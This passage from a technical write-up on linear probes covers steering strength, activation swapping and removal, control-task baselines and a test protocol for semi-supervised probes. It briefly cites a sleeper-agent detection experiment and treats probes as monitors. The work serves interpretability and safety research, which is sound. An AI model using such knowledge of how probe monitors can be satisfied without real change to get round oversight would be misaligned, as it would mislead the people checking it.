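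RAPTOR's handling of scale shows the conflict between decoding and steering. It divides each coordinate $j$ of the activation by its standard deviation $s_j$, fits a weight $w_j$, and uses $w_j/s_j$ as the direction in the original space, which is correct for a decoder. If the coordinates were uncorrelated, the conversion from Haufe and colleagues would give $s_jw_j$ instead. When one coordinate has ten times the standard deviation of another, the two rules differ by a factor of 100 in the relative weight they give those coordinates.

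RAPTOR also sets the strength of steering by the probe's own score. If $g(h)$ is the score of an activation $h$ and $g_0$ is the target, it adds the direction with strength

$$\alpha=\frac{g_0-g(h)}{\lVert\omega\rVert},$$

where $\omega$ is the probe's weight vector in the original space, provided that the score is still below the target. This keeps the push as small as possible, but it guarantees only that the probe's score changes. A distractor probe reaches its target just as easily, so a test has to measure the model's output.

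### Swapping and removing

Choosing a strength is unnecessary if the researcher swaps the part of the activation along the direction between two prompts. For a unit vector $v$ and activations $x_A$ and $x_B$, the patched activation is

$$x'=(v\cdot x_A)\,v+\big[x_B-(v\cdot x_B)\,v\big].$$

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, tried this on GPT-J with pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". If $v$ carries gender, the patched run should give "pink" the same probability as an unpatched run on the other prompt. Ordinary probes' directions failed this test in GPT-J but worked better in GPT-2. RLACE, which searches for a direction whose removal stops linear classifiers from separating the classes, found one that also worked on harder sentences and partly on French ones.

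Fabien lists three weaknesses of the test. It needs pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept. A direction that also carries other information can pass, so he measured the effect on unrelated facts too. And success on the chosen prompts doesn't guarantee success on others. The third weakness mattered for his own method, which trains $v$ to make the swap succeed. The method slightly outperformed RLACE at first, but he later added that it worked much less well on automatically altered web text and that removing the direction didn't consistently reduce gender bias on benchmarks.

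Removing a direction, $x\leftarrow x-(v\cdot x)v$, tests whether the model needs it. Removal can have no effect even when the model uses the direction, if another direction supplies the same information. This may have happened when Maiya and colleagues removed preference directions. Removing a direction therefore tests something different from adding it, and a negative result is weaker evidence when it comes from removal.

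### Control labels and random directions

All of these scores need a baseline, because a flexible probe or an easy dataset can produce a high score. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a baseline in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels has enough capacity to memorise words, so its accuracy on a real property is less informative. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real property minus accuracy on the control task.

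When a concept is a property of whole texts, the arbitrary labels must be assigned to something that recurs across texts. If every review gets its own random label, held-out accuracy is 50% by construction, so the control is uninformative. Giving each product a random label and testing on new reviews of the same products would measure how well the probe can recognise products.

The scores of random directions show how easy a task is, and Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment used the best of 1,000 for this purpose. Part of any such best score is luck. With 50 positive and 50 negative examples, the best of 1,000 independent, uninformative directions would still reach an AUROC of about 0.70 if the labels were used to choose its sign. In intervention tests, the random pushes should be the same length as the push along the probe's direction. Quemy found that pushes of equal length changed GPT-2's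 output by very different amounts depending on the direction, so a push along the suspected distractor's direction is a useful second control.

Another control for semi-supervised probes needs no new labels. The researcher shuffles the labels among the few labelled examples, keeps the unlabelled activations, and repeats the whole training procedure several times. If the shuffled runs end at the same direction as the real one, up to sign, then the unlabelled activations, not the labels, determined that direction. In the two-coordinate model, self-training by difference in means would fail this control, because it ends near the distractor axis with either real or shuffled labels. When the concept is the most salient feature, the shuffled runs would also end at the concept's direction, so agreement is a reason to look for a distractor but does not prove that the probe found one.

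### A protocol for a semi-supervised probe

Before training, the researcher should list the suspected distractors, such as length, topic, source and opinions mentioned in the prompt, and measure the variance along each. The researcher then runs the tests in order of effort, starting with the one that takes the least work.

| Order | Test | Extra labels | Failure it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the training with shuffled labels | None | The unlabelled activations alone determine the direction |
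| 2 | Compare with labels-only probes, with and without whitening, and with random directions | About 100, chosen at random | The unlabelled data don't help, or they do harm |
| 3 | Compare accuracy where a distractor agrees and disagrees with the concept | About 30 of each kind per distractor | The probe relies on the distractor |
| 4 | Swap and add the direction on prompts where concept and distractor come apart | About 50 matched pairs | The model doesn't use the direction, or uses it for something else |
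| 5 | Compare with a reference direction fitted on two halves | Hundreds to thousands | The probe points away from the direction that many labels give |

With a hundred balanced labels, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.045, though the error is usually smaller for the difference between two probes tested on the same examples. If a distractor is balanced and independent of the concept, those hundred labels include about 50 agreements and 50 disagreements, so the third test needs no extra labels. If the distractor agrees with the concept on 95% of examples, finding 30 disagreements by random sampling takes about 600 labels, so it is better to write them deliberately or to search among examples with an unusual value of the distractor. The matched pairs for the fourth test need no separate labelling if the researcher writes them to differ in the concept, but the prompts must elicit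 behaviour that depends on the concept.

The comparison with a reference comes last because it takes the most work and its result is the hardest to interpret. A researcher who only wants a monitor can stop after the third test. Someone who wants to steer the model also needs the fourth, and should run it on both the probe's direction and the difference in means.

The first two tests require extra labels, so someone who began with 32 now has more than 130. Before concluding that the unlabelled activations were worth using, they would first need to train an ordinary probe on all of these labels and test it on fresh examples. For tasks that people can't check, the second and third tests can be run only on an easier substitute.

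The semi-supervised studies have mostly tested prediction. Canavan and colleagues and EleutherAI ran parts of the second and third tests. Scoville and colleagues and Park and colleagues compared their methods with versions trained on the labels alone, which is part of the second test, but planted no distractor. None of these groups measured how a model's behaviour changes when its activations are moved along a direction learned from labelled and unlabelled data together. The closest results are for label-free probes, and come from Marks and Tegmark's interventions with CCS and Maiya and colleagues' removal of preference directions.
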